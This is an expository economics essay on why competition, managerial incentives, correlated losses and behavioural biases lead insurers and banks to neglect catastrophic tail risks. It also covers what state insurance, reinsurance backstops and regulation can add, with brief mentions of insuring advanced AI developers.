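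The bank's choice depends heavily on its patience. A bank with a discount factor of 0.95 would choose prudence at deposit rates up to about 6.8%, while a less patient bank, with a factor of 0.8, would gamble even if it paid depositors no interest. Managers who expect to leave within a few years may behave like the less patient bank.

A gambling bank also has a reason to take its rivals' customers. At a deposit rate of 3.5% the two strategies are equally valuable, but a gambling bank expects to earn $8.20 this year on each extra $100 of deposits, against $6.50 for a prudent one. It can afford to offer a slightly higher rate, attract more deposits and gamble with them. Hellmann and colleagues show that if depositors move easily enough between banks and no regulator intervenes, the only stable outcome in which banks behave alike is for all of them to gamble and hold no capital.

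Capital requirements put the owners' money at risk, which discourages gambling. But capital is expensive, so the requirements also lower future profits and give the bank less to lose if it fails. Hellmann and colleagues find that the second effect can be larger for very patient banks. They favour a ceiling on deposit rates alongside capital rules. For insurers the equivalent would be a minimum premium, which would protect careful firms at their customers' expense. The protection might be incomplete, because insurers could compete in other ways, as American banks did under the deposit-rate ceilings of the 1960s and 1970s by offering extra branches and free gifts such as toasters.

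Other economists have found reasons why competition might make banks safer. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, modeled a market where borrowers choose how much risk to take, and those who owe more interest choose riskier projects. Competition lowers loan rates, so borrowers take less risk and fewer of them default. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that lower loan rates also reduce the interest banks collect from borrowers who repay, which banks need to absorb losses. In their model, the risk of failure can fall as the first few competitors enter and then rise as more arrive.

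So theory does not settle whether competition makes banks riskier. It is a little clearer for insurers of natural disasters, because Boyd and De Nicolò's result depends on prices changing borrowers' behaviour, and a lower premium cannot make an earthquake less likely.

### Managers judged against their rivals

Managers may gain from ignoring the risk of a catastrophe even when their firm would lose. In 1931 John Maynard Keynes joked that a "sound" banker is one who goes bankrupt in the usual way and at the same time as everyone else, since nobody can then blame him. A banker who avoids the danger may lose his job in years without a crisis because he earns less than his peers.

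Rajan (2005), then head of research at the International Monetary Fund, applied similar reasoning to modern finance in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* In the 1950s and 1960s, he wrote, bank managers earned largely fixed salaries, faced little competition and feared that nervous depositors would withdraw their money. This made them very cautious, though the system was inefficient. After deregulation, investment managers' pay depended much more on their returns, especially relative to their peers', and they also earned more by attracting new investors. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach estimate in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* that, for the average hedge fund, the incentive to attract new investors is at least 1.4 times as strong as performance fees and the manager's own stake combined.

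Rajan thought such managers would be tempted by tail risk because it is the easiest kind to hide. A position that pays well in most years and loses heavily in a rare one makes its manager look skilled until the loss occurs. Managers would also be tempted to copy one another to avoid falling behind. In a boom the two temptations reinforce each other, since a manager who takes the same hidden risk as his peers will not look much worse than they do if it goes wrong. Rajan still believed financial development had made the world much better off on balance, and he called for more research on how large the danger was.

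*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how easily a manager can fake skill this way. Suppose he has $100 million of his investors' money and no talent. He sells cover against a disaster that has a 3.85% chance of happening each year, at the fair price of 3.85 cents per $1 of cover. If he sells $104 million of cover, he collects $4 million, so he has exactly enough to pay every buyer. He keeps the full $104 million in safe bonds. He reports a return 4% above the safe rate in any year without the disaster, but his investors lose everything if it happens. On average he adds nothing, because a 96.15% chance of $104 million is worth $100 million.

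The chance that he can report an excess return of e every year for T years is

(1 + e)^−T

A manager who fakes returns of 4% a year above the safe rate has a 68% chance of lasting ten years and a 46% chance of lasting twenty. Higher returns are harder to fake for long, and at 10% a year above the safe rate the chance of lasting ten years is only 39%.

Unlike the careless insurer, this manager holds enough to pay the people who buy cover from him. But he misleads his investors, who pay him for a talent he does not have. In an example with larger bets, Foster and Young's manager starts with $100 million and charges the usual hedge fund fees, 2% of assets and 20% of returns above a benchmark. He expects to earn more than $19 million in five years, and the fund has a 59% chance of closing without ever having crashed.

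The calculation assumes that insurance sells at its fair price. Sellers of insurance against falls in the stock market used to earn much more than the fair price, but *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) documents a decline in this extra return. When insurance sells for more than its expected cost, the manager who sells it does earn his investors an extra return, but as a reward for bearing risk, which is not evidence of talent.

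Investors cannot expect to tell from a manager's results whether he is faking talent. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, imagine an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or not, and then sees him beat the market by 8% every year. She would need about 38 years of returns to be 95% sure of his talent. If he beat the market by 4% a year, she would need about 75 years.

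Postponing bonuses does little to deter managers from taking tail risks. Noe and Young describe a trader who beats the market by 5% a year but runs a 5% yearly risk of wiping out his fund. His bonus is a fifth of the excess return. If he lasts five years, annual bonuses total about 5% of the fund. A single payment at the end would be 5.6%, because the excess returns compound, and he has a 77% chance of lasting long enough to collect it.

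Making managers invest in their own funds does not solve the problem either. The bets are fair, so the manager's stake keeps its expected value, and he also earns a large fee. A risk-averse manager would gamble less, though Foster and Young think he would typically still fake some return. They also considered requiring a deposit that managers would lose if they performed badly. A penalty harsh enough to keep out unskilled managers who care only about average earnings would also keep out skilled managers, because the skilled ones could earn more by investing the deposit themselves.

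Foster and Young conclude in the published version of *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010) that deferred bonuses and clawbacks (rules that make managers return past bonuses) leave room for gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp studied how such rules affect a bank manager's effort to control risk, and found that strict ones can backfire. All of these results concern what managers could do and cannot show how many actually do it.

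### Paying someone to watch for a catastrophe

A firm that wants to take tail risk seriously has to employ people to look for it, and it is hard to know whether they are doing the job. Noe and Young give the example of a bank worth £1 billion that has a 1% chance of collapse unless its risk manager is diligent. Diligence costs him £10,000 worth of effort, and nobody can observe it. The bank can only pay him a sum P if it survives. If he does nothing, he still collects P 99% of the time, so he will make the effort only if

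P − 10,000 ≥ 0.99P

The bank must therefore pay the risk manager at least £1 million for £10,000 of effort. A scientist whose effort gives a 1% chance of a valuable invention also needs a £1 million bonus, but the firm pays it only if she succeeds, so the expected cost is £10,000. Allowing for a typical dislike of risk lowers the risk manager's pay to about £330,000, still 33 times the value of his effort.

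The bank in this example would pay, since his diligence is worth £10 million to it on average. But if the chance of collapse were 0.1%, the required payment would rise to £10 million and the expected benefit would fall to £1 million. The bank would then leave the risk unwatched, even though watching it would be worth a hundred times the effort. This is a reason to expect even firms without competitors to neglect the rarest catastrophes. This reason is weaker where staff take pride in their work or a supervisor can check it, and Noe and Young put more hope in professional ethics and monitoring than in bonuses.

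### Risks that buyers and sellers both overlook

In the models so far, the people selling the risk understand it. *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) describes a market in which neither investors nor the banks that sell to them think about certain unlikely events. Investors badly want safe assets, and banks create them by dividing up the income from riskier ones.

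Suppose a pool of mortgages will pay 120 if the economy grows, 90 in a downturn and 60 in a severe recession. Banks can safely promise investors 60. If everyone forgets that a severe recession is possible, banks will promise 90 and investors will believe that this is equally safe. In a severe recession the pool pays only 60, so investors lose a third of what they expected.

The trouble can start before a recession, if a little bad news reminds investors of the possibility they had forgotten and they rush to sell. The banks buy back some of the securities but cannot afford them all, so prices fall sharply even if nobody has borrowed to invest. According to the paper, this happened to American mortgage securities in 2007, and to an earlier type of mortgage security in the early 1990s, when interest rates fell and homeowners repaid their loans much sooner than expected.

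Banks lost a great deal on these securities, which suggests that they had not understood the danger. But this does not rule out Rajan's explanation, because managers may have collected bonuses for years on positions that later ruined their banks. Changing how banks pay their managers could help if the managers knew about the risk, but would do little about a risk that nobody had thought of.

*Neglected Risks*, by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, presents a later model of why so many people forget the same risk at once. In the model, a run of good news makes investors think of good times as typical and pay too little attention to bad ones. A few bad reports do not change their minds, but enough of them cause a sudden reversal and a crisis. The careful observer in the earlier example also became less worried after 50 quiet years, but these investors lower their guard more than the evidence justifies,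 which the observer did not.

### Reputation, future profits and mutual ownership

Firms have reasons to be careful. The bank in the example stayed prudent when its future profits were large enough, and an insurer with a good reputation has similar profits to protect. The profits needed to keep a firm prudent depend on how rare the catastrophe is.

The careful insurer described earlier charges 6 a year to cover a loss of 100 that has a 1% chance of happening each year. It holds 100 of capital, which costs 5 a year. If it secretly gave up the capital and kept the same price, it would save 5 in capital costs and 1 in expected claims it could no longer pay, but it would have a 1% chance each year of losing the business. Keeping the capital is worthwhile only if the business is worth more than 600, six times the loss it insures. That threshold would be 150 for a loss with a 10% yearly chance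 and 5,100 for one with a 0.1% chance. In a fully competitive market, a premium of 6 would only just cover costs, so the business would be worth almost nothing.

Reputation therefore works best against frequent failures that customers can see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews the economic literature and similarly concludes that markets discipline firms most over small risks and product accidents, and too little over catastrophes that harm outsiders. Reputation may also fail when a catastrophe ruins many firms at once, as in Keynes's joke, because it may not damage the reputation of any one of them.

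The policyholders of a mutual insurer own it, so they receive the savings if it holds too little capital but also bear the losses if it cannot pay their claims. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, prefers a mutual for insuring the developers of advanced AI against catastrophes. A mutual may also build up the spare capital that kept firms alive in Dutta and Radner's model more easily, because it has no shareholders demanding that the money be paid out.

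The managers of a mutual insurer can still neglect tail risk if its members judge them by this year's premium. A mutual also cannot sell shares to rebuild its capital after a large loss, so it has to save in advance, and a cheaper rival may attract its members in the meantime.

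## Theories of why catastrophes go uninsured and what the state can add

Even if every insurer modelled disasters well and no manager could gain by ignoring them, many catastrophes would still go uninsured. In a review of fifty years of American disaster insurance, Marcoux and Wagner (2023) note that rare, extreme and geographically concentrated losses complicate both supply and demand. Economists have proposed several explanations, which call for different remedies. Some involve competition as a cause, while others would apply equally to an insurer with no competitors.

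### Losses that arrive together

In the earlier example, all the houses on one earthquake fault fell at once. Real losses seldom have such a tight link, but a weak one is enough to spoil pooling. If each of n policies has a loss with standard deviation σ, and every pair of losses has correlation ρ, then

standard deviation of the average loss = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For 10,000 independent houses, this was about $32. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about $318, and selling more policies cannot bring it below $316, because the first term under the root does not depend on n. Carolyn Kousky and Roger Cooke call correlations this small micro-correlations. An insurer can easily miss them when it looks at a few policies at a time.

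The insurer has to hold capital against the uncertainty that remains, and Jaffee and Russell argue that American institutions discouraged this. Accounting rules stopped insurers from setting up reserves for disasters that had not yet happened, and tax rules gave them no incentive to save. Suppose an insurer puts aside 1 a year for a future disaster. If the government taxes this money as profit at 25%, the insurer has 37.5 instead of 50 after 50 years without a disaster, ignoring interest. Managers also feared that large liquid assets would attract a takeover. A buyer who thought the reserve excessive could pay it out, so a careful insurer might lose its capital even if it kept all its customers.

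Prices are high when sellers must prove that they can pay. Froot studied USAA, a mutual insurer for American military officers and their families, which bought $400 million of hurricane cover from investors in 1997. The investors put up the whole sum as collateral. Their expected loss was 0.63% a year and they received 5.76%, or 9.1 times as much. A few months earlier, California's earthquake fund had agreed to pay a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway 6.3 times the expected loss for $1.05 billion of cover. Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million on the news, which suggests that its shareholders thought the price favored Berkshire.

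Froot partly blames such prices on market power, which is a sign of too little competition rather than too much. In *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, Froot and O'Connell examined American catastrophe reinsurance from 1970 to 1994 and found that market power did not fully explain the prices. Reinsurers' high cost of capital also seemed to matter.

These findings do not refute the claim that competition leads insurers to underprice tail risk. USAA's contract required collateral, so a careless seller could not have undercut its investors by setting aside no money for claims. Homeowners do not ask their insurers for collateral, so underpricing is more likely in the policies they buy.

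Even customers who understand the danger may end up without insurance. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) presents a model in which customers know that many of them will claim at once. At low prices, demand can rise with the price, plausibly because an insurer that charges very little will be unable to pay everyone. The market can then fail and not recover. Well-informed customers would avoid the careless insurer in the earlier example, but they might not find a better one.

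### Heavy tails and pools that nobody starts

Diversification can fail even when losses are independent, if their tails are heavy enough. Suppose the chance that a risk causes a loss above x is about x^−α, so that a lower α means a heavier tail. If n insurers share n such risks equally, the chance that each insurer's share exceeds some very large x is about

n × (nx)^−α = n^(1−α) × x^−α

This is because one of the n losses has to exceed nx. With α = 3, sharing 100 risks makes a very large loss 10,000 times less likely for each insurer. With α = 1.5 it becomes only 10 times less likely, and with α = 0.8, 2.5 times more likely. Insured losses cannot exceed the value of the insured property, so the last result cannot hold for losses of any size, but it may still hold for losses large enough to ruin an insurer.

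Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, model insurers that have limited liability and face heavy-tailed risks. These insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to join a reinsurance market, even though the market has enough capacity to share all the risk.

In a simplified example, each insurer has 10 of capital and covers one region, which has a 1% yearly chance of a loss of 100. The regions' losses are independent. Insurers that form a pool pledge all their capital to pay one another's claims.

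| Insurers in the pool | Combined capital | Yearly chance that they cannot pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 50 | 4.9% |
| 9 | 90 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 200 | 0.1% |

Until the pool has ten members, it cannot pay for even one disaster, so each new member only adds another disaster that could make them all fail. Once it has ten, every member is safer than it would be alone. No insurer wants to join early, so the pool may never form. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency might help insurers coordinate. In the example, a government could solve the problem by getting ten insurers to join on the same day, without paying any claims itself.

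### Harm to neighbours and the benefits of prevention

Sprinklers make a house cheaper to insure and also protect the house next door, which another company may cover. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The Economics of Catastrophes*, points out that an insurer would charge owners for the danger they pose to their neighbours only if it covered most or all of the neighbourhood. But insurers prefer to spread their risks over many places, and a new insurer could undercut the dominant one by selling a single policy and ignoring the danger to other houses. The newcomer's price would be too low for the neighbourhood as a whole, even if it modelled its own losses perfectly.

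Zeckhauser also describes ten landowners on a river who would share equally the 100 that a flood would cost. Each can gain 1 by filling in marshland for building, but this makes a flood more likely. The group does best if only one owner builds, as someone who owned all the land would choose, but six will build. This happens if, for example, the first owner to build adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a flood, the second adds 2.4, and each later owner adds 1.6 more than the one before. The sixth adds 8.8 points, which costs the group 8.8 on average. She pays only a tenth of that, 0.88, so she builds to gain 1. Together the six gain 6 and add 28.8 to the expected cost of floods.

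Prevention has the reverse problem, because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. If research costing 10 would save the insurance industry 40, one of 20 equal insurers would save only 2, and so would lose money by funding it alone. Trout reviews models in which competition reduces spending on safety research, since each firm has fewer sales over which to recover a fixed cost. Competition has no such effect in the simplest models of accidents that harm outsiders, and studies of pollution control have had conflicting results. American car insurers overcame the problem by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes, but Trout considers such cooperation exceptional.

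Governments face the same difficulty with risks that cross borders. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh describes the survival of the species as a global public good. A country that makes its laboratories safer protects every other country, but its own taxpayers pay for it. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. Leigh applies the argument to engineered pandemics and advanced AI, where developers keep much of the profit from a new capability while rivals and later generations share the benefits of safeguards.

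### What a single insurer would change

Imagine that one company sold all the catastrophe insurance in a country. Some of these problems would disappear, and others would hardly change.

| Problem | With a single insurer | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave for a rival that ignores tail risk | Disappears, though the owners could still hold too little capital | Set and enforce capital requirements |
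| Losses arrive together, so capital is expensive | Remains | Reinsure the largest losses |
| Insurers wait for others to join a pool | Disappears if the company has enough capital | Organise a pool |
| Policyholders endanger one another | Shrinks, because the company pays for both sides | Set building rules or tax dangerous activities |
| Policyholders endanger uninsured people | Remains | Impose liability or regulate |
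| Other insurers benefit from prevention | Disappears | Fund research or require insurers to share its cost |
| Other countries and future generations benefit from prevention | Remains | Fund prevention and negotiate with other governments |

A monopolist could charge far more than it costs to provide cover, because customers would have nowhere else to go. But comparing monopoly with competition shows a gap in the two-step argument. The problems that competition creates mostly call for rules or coordination, while public money is most useful for dealing with the cost of capital, which would be a problem even without competition.

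### The power to compel, tax and borrow

The historian David Moss made a broad case for the state as a manager of risk in *When All Else Fails* (2002). A private insurer has to persuade people to buy cover, and those in most danger are usually the most eager to buy it. If safer customers leave, the price rises for everyone else and more of them leave. A government can prevent this by requiring everybody to take part. It can also tax people who never bought a policy, and lenders trust its promises because it can raise money this way.

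This lets the state pay for a catastrophe afterwards. The careful insurer described earlier pays 5 a year to hold 100 of capital against an event with a 1% yearly chance. A government could instead hold no capital, borrow 100 when the event happens, and repay the loan over 30 years for 5.1 a year at 3% interest. Taxpayers would pay about as much a year as the insurer's customers do, but only for the 30 years after an event that happens about once a century.

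Taxes discourage work and investment, so raising $1 costs the economy more than $1. Even if it costs $1.30, the expected cost of state cover in this example is 1.3 a year, compared with a private premium of 6. But this comparison understates the cost of state cover, because investors charge partly for bearing risk, and taxpayers bear that risk without being paid for it.

### Sharing a loss among millions of people

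Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that this hidden cost can almost vanish when a government spreads a risk widely enough. Suppose n people equally share a loss L with variance σ². Each bears L/n, which has variance σ²/n². To avoid a small risk, a person with risk aversion A would pay about half of A times its variance. Therefore

cost of risk per person ≈ ½ × A × σ²/n²

total cost of risk ≈ n × ½ × A × σ²/n² = ½ × A × σ²/n

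When n people share a risk, each person's cost of bearing it falls as 1/n², so the total cost across all n people falls as 1/n. The total expected loss stays the same.

Zeckhauser compares a disaster that costs 100,000 Americans $10,000 each with one that costs every American $4. Both cost about $1 billion, but the second would cause little hardship. Suppose each disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and people have incomes of $50,000 and a fairly ordinary dislike of risk (relative risk aversion of 2). The expected loss is $10 million in both cases, but bearing the risk adds a cost of about $2 million in the first and $800 in the second.

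Private investors can spread risk this way too, since a company with millions of shareholders also divides a loss into tiny pieces. Froot notes that losses from natural disasters are largely unrelated to financial wealth, so in a perfect market premiums would be close to expected losses. Arrow and Lind's result therefore supports state insurance only where something stops investors from spreading the risk as cheaply as the state can, such as the tax and accounting rules that Jaffee and Russell describe.

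The result also requires that the loss be unrelated to people's other income. If B is each person's other income, the full expression is

total cost of risk ≈ ½ × A × σ²/n − A × Cov(B, L)

When incomes fall in the same years as the loss, the covariance is negative, so the second term adds to the cost. This term does not contain n, so sharing the loss among more people does not reduce it. Suppose the $1 billion disaster always comes with a recession that costs every American $5,000. The total risk cost of sharing the loss among the whole population is then about $2 million, the same as if 100,000 people whose other income was safe bore it alone.

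Zeckhauser calls risks large enough to affect everyone "generic", and gives nuclear war and a worldwide recession as examples. A government can still spread the cost over time by borrowing, but it needs lenders who have money to spare after the disaster. Braun, Eling and Freyschmidt, in *Risk Sharing for Extreme Events*, add that this reasoning may not hold for governments with strained finances.

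### A backstop for the largest losses

The state can use its borrowing power without insuring everything. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, distinguish catastrophes, which are too big for one insurer, from cataclysms, which would upset the whole insurance market. Insurers in California and Florida can protect each other from a catastrophe by swapping earthquake risk for hurricane risk. Such swaps would not protect them from a cataclysm, so a government backstop has a clearer purpose there.

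Braun and colleagues modelled how a backstop would affect private cover. In their model, a company with equity of 50 chooses how much insurance to buy, and insurers can pass some of the risk to reinsurers and investors. They based the size of the losses on the revenue of small American businesses between January 2020 and January 2022.

| | No backstop announced | State promises to pay losses above 125 |
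|---|---|---|
| Company buys private cover up to | 85 | 110 |
| Average cost to the state | 17.5 | 16.2 |

In the first case, the state ends up paying whatever exceeds the private cover. In the second, it announces in advance the level of loss at which its help will begin, the company buys more insurance, and the state's average cost falls by about 7%. This assumes that a company that isn't promised help doesn't expect any. If it did expect a rescue, it would probably buy less than 85 of cover, which would strengthen the case for announcing a limit.

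In Braun and colleagues' model, the company buys a good deal of private cover even without a backstop. The backstop therefore extends the private market rather than creating it, which is a weaker claim than theirs that it is necessary. The cost of capital has an effect of similar size. When reinsurance is unavailable, the company chooses cover up to 90 if holding capital costs insurers an extra 5% a year, but only up to 70 if it costs an extra 10%.

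### The Samaritan's dilemma

Help from the state can also discourage people from insuring themselves. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan described the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which someone wants to help others, but helping makes them less likely to look after themselves.

Suppose a homeowner has a 1% chance of losing 100 in a flood. Full insurance is worth 2 to her, 1 for the expected loss and 1 for avoiding the risk. A policy costs 1.5, so she buys it. If she then comes to expect that the government will give her 60 if she is uninsured, the policy protects her from only the remaining 40. It is now worth about 0.56 to her, because the expected loss falls to 0.4 and the cost of risk, which is proportional to the square of the loss, falls to 0.16. She cancels the policy, and taxpayers pay 60 if the flood comes.

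Charity hazard is the tendency to go without insurance because one expects government aid. The government would like homeowners to believe that it will pay nothing after a flood, but once a flood has happened it must choose between paying and leaving voters homeless, and homeowners know it will prefer to pay. Trout extends the point to critical industries, which governments cannot credibly promise to let fail. Uninsured homeowners and businesses may therefore seem to neglect tail risk when they have correctly predicted that the government will help them.

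The dilemma is a strong objection to free relief but a weaker one to state insurance. A government that knows it will pay anyway can require people to buy insurance beforehand, or charge them for its own promise to pay. Homeowners then pay for help they would otherwise get free, and higher premiums for riskier houses can discourage building in dangerous places.

The benefit of state insurance depends on charging the right premium. George Priest, a law professor, argued in 1996 that governments are worse than private insurers at matching premiums to risk, so public cover can encourage people to expose themselves to danger. Suppose a house by a river has a 3% yearly chance of losing 100, and its owner values the location at 2 a year. At a premium of 3, she would live somewhere else. If the state charged 1, she would build there, and the country would lose a net 1 a year on average.

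Zeckhauser blames political pressure for such pricing. He thinks this pressure also deters officials from exposing risky practices, as in the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Moving insurance to the state can therefore recreate the first problem, with the pressure coming from voters instead of customers.

### Insurer, reinsurer, regulator or preventer

A government that sells insurance directly can make everyone join, but it has to set every household's premium. If it sells reinsurance instead, private companies set those premiums and still lose money if they get them wrong. Braun and colleagues describe a proposal by Christopher Lewis and Kevin Murdock for the state to sell reinsurance only above the level at which private cover runs out, so that it does not undercut private sellers. Such reinsurance uses the state's borrowing power and limits the political pressure on household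 premiums, though the government still has to decide what to charge insurers.

Regulation deals more directly with careless competitors, through the capital rules mentioned earlier. But regulators also misjudge risks and are sometimes too strict. Zeckhauser cites American asbestos rules that implied a value of more than $120 million for each life saved. Viscusi and Zeckhauser put the value of preventing a death at about $9 million, based on the choices people make about other risks.

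Only prevention helps with losses that money cannot repair. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that insurance should replace lost earnings and pay medical bills, but that for deaths the emphasis should be on deterring whoever creates the risk. But governments can choose the wrong kind of prevention. Zeckhauser gives the example of a town that can build a levee or preserve wetlands that absorb floodwater. The table shows the damage if a flood happens.

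| Height of the flood | Chance | No protection | Levee | Wetlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12 feet | 2 in 3 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Above 12 feet | 1 in 3 | 100 | 150 | 80 |
| Average damage | | 47 | 50 | 37 |

The levee is the worst choice on average, because water that breaks through it does more damage than an ordinary flood. But Zeckhauser thinks people might well choose it because it prevents all damage in two floods out of three. Officials who build it could get credit for years, even though it makes the worst flood more damaging.

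No insurance can cover the largest catastrophes. Zeckhauser worked for an insurance company in the early 1960s, where staff understood that it would pay nothing after a major war because its assets would be gone. The company decided not to write this into its contracts. A government could not insure against human extinction either, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. The state can help only by making extinction less likely. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI can be worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

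## Experiments on how people treat rare, large losses

A careful insurer needs customers who will pay for cover against a rare disaster and who prefer an insurer that could pay their claims. Psychologists and economists have tested both conditions, mostly on students playing for small sums.

### Paying for cover against unlikely losses

If two risks have the same expected loss, someone who dislikes risk should pay more to insure against the rarer one. A 1% chance of losing 100 and a 10% chance of losing 10 both have an expected loss of 1, but the variance is 99 for the rarer loss and 9 for the more likely one. By the formula used earlier for the cost of risk, the amount worth paying above the expected loss is about 11 times as large for the rarer loss.

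*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic and colleagues, 1977) reports a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against small, fairly likely losses than against large, unlikely ones. The paper discusses two possible reasons. People may dislike a sure loss, such as a premium, more than a gamble with the same average loss, or they may ignore any danger whose probability falls below some threshold.

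Later work weakens the evidence for this result. Michael Theil, an insurance researcher in Vienna, reports that other studies found a weaker effect and that his own results also differed. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (Robinson, Botzen and Zhou, 2021) notes that people make fewer odd insurance choices when real money is at stake.

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) did use real money in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*. People bid for insurance against a $4 loss whose probability ranged from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. A similar split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. A threshold could explain why some people bid nothing, but neither of Slovic's explanations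 accounts for why others bid too much.

In the earlier example of two insurers, people who bid zero would turn down even the careless rival's price of 0.5. Those who bid high might accept the careful insurer's price of 6, but only if they had a reason to prefer that insurer to its rival.

Few people need insurance against losing $40, so the zero bids might only mean that the stakes were too small to matter. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums. Many participants still did not want to pay anything, which makes that explanation less likely, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the odds vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. People may be more willing to insure against dangers whose odds nobody knows.

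People also struggle to tell one small chance from another. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could judge how safe different plants were. They needed a good deal of context, which the researchers concluded should include comparisons with risks people already have feelings about. An insurer that advertised a 0.1% yearly chance of failure might therefore win few customers from a rival with a 1% chance.

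*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) discusses the simple remedy of stating the chance over a longer period. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 26% chance of at least one flood over 30 years.

Companies may also dismiss small chances. *High Stakes Decision Making* compares the zero bids in the laboratory to the chemical industry's view of accident risk before the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The parallel is only suggestive, because a firm without the assets to pay for the damage it caused could have taken too little care even if it had estimated the risk accurately.

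### Avoiding insurers that might not pay

Customers seem to care a great deal about an insurer's safety once someone tells them about the danger. *Probabilistic Insurance* reports survey data in which people wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a 1% risk that the insurer would not pay, even though that risk lowers the average value of the policy by only about 1%. If people behaved this way in a real market, an insurer with a 1% risk of not paying would have to charge less than $80 to compete with a completely safe one charging $100.

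Biener, Landmann and Santana, in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, found a similar aversion in a large behavioural experiment. A known risk of the insurer not paying lowered demand for insurance by 17.1 percentage points, and uncertainty about that risk lowered it by 14.5 points.

These results suggest that the careful insurer loses customers mainly because customers do not know which firm is safe. If a regulator published credible estimates of each insurer's chance of failure, the careful insurer might win some business. But customers who distrust all insurers equally will buy less from the careful one too. And if customers cannot tell a 0.1% chance of failure from a 1% chance, they may demand the same discount from a firm with either risk.

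### Learning from small samples

Most people have never seen an estimate of their insurer's chance of failure, so they have to rely on what they have observed. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who learned about a gamble from experience with people who read a description of it. Half of the 100 students recruited in Haifa read the possible payoffs and their odds. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money. Each point was worth 2 cents.

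One of the six problems resembles a decision about insurance. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2 points. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned from experience.

When the choice was between winning 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of winning 32, 20% of the students who had learned from experience took the gamble, compared with 48% of those who had read the odds. A greater liking for risk therefore does not explain the choices of the students with experience. In both problems, they acted as if the rare event mattered less than it should. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

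Small samples explain much of this. The students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or around seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event that happens 10% of the time. In the problem that resembles insurance, 12 of the 25 students who learned from experience saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

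When people judge a rare event from a small sample, more of them underestimate its chance than overestimate it. The average estimate is still not too low, because the few who see the event overestimate its chance. If 1,000 people each drew 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, 392 would see the loss less often than expected and 323 would see it more often. The imbalance can be larger for rarer events. In the earlier example of a 1% yearly chance, the 61% of people who see no disaster in 50 years might put the chance at zero, while the rest would put it at 2% or more.

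Recent draws also influenced the students' final choices more than earlier ones did. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of those choices, and the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so this too makes people underweight it.

Researchers disagree about whether people also underweight the rare events they have seen. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error alone explains the difference between the two groups. If that is right, longer records or a good catastrophe model should correct the mistake. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. If so, people may still give too little weight to a disaster that appears in the records.

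Insurers have both a model that gives the odds and their own memory of quiet years. Each student in Hertwig's experiment had only one kind of information, so the experiment cannot show whether an underwriter would trust the model over her memory. Hertwig and colleagues think doctors may be in the same position as insurers when it comes to vaccines, since they know the statistics on side effects but have treated many children who had none. Most catastrophes are also much rarer than anything the students faced, because the experiment counted any event with a chance of 20% or less as rare, and its rarest event had a chance of 2.5%.

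### Rankings and rare losses

Rajan feared that investment managers would take hidden risks to avoid falling behind their peers. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments on how rankings affect risk-taking, with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. A 2016 draft, covering 204 professionals, describes the main experiment in detail. Each professional started with €90 and had a one in five chance of receiving their final wealth in cash. For eight periods they divided their money between a safe asset that returned 1.5% and a risky one that returned 3.6% on average. They could borrow to put up to twice their wealth in the risky asset. After each period, some saw an anonymous league table of six people, which did not affect their pay.

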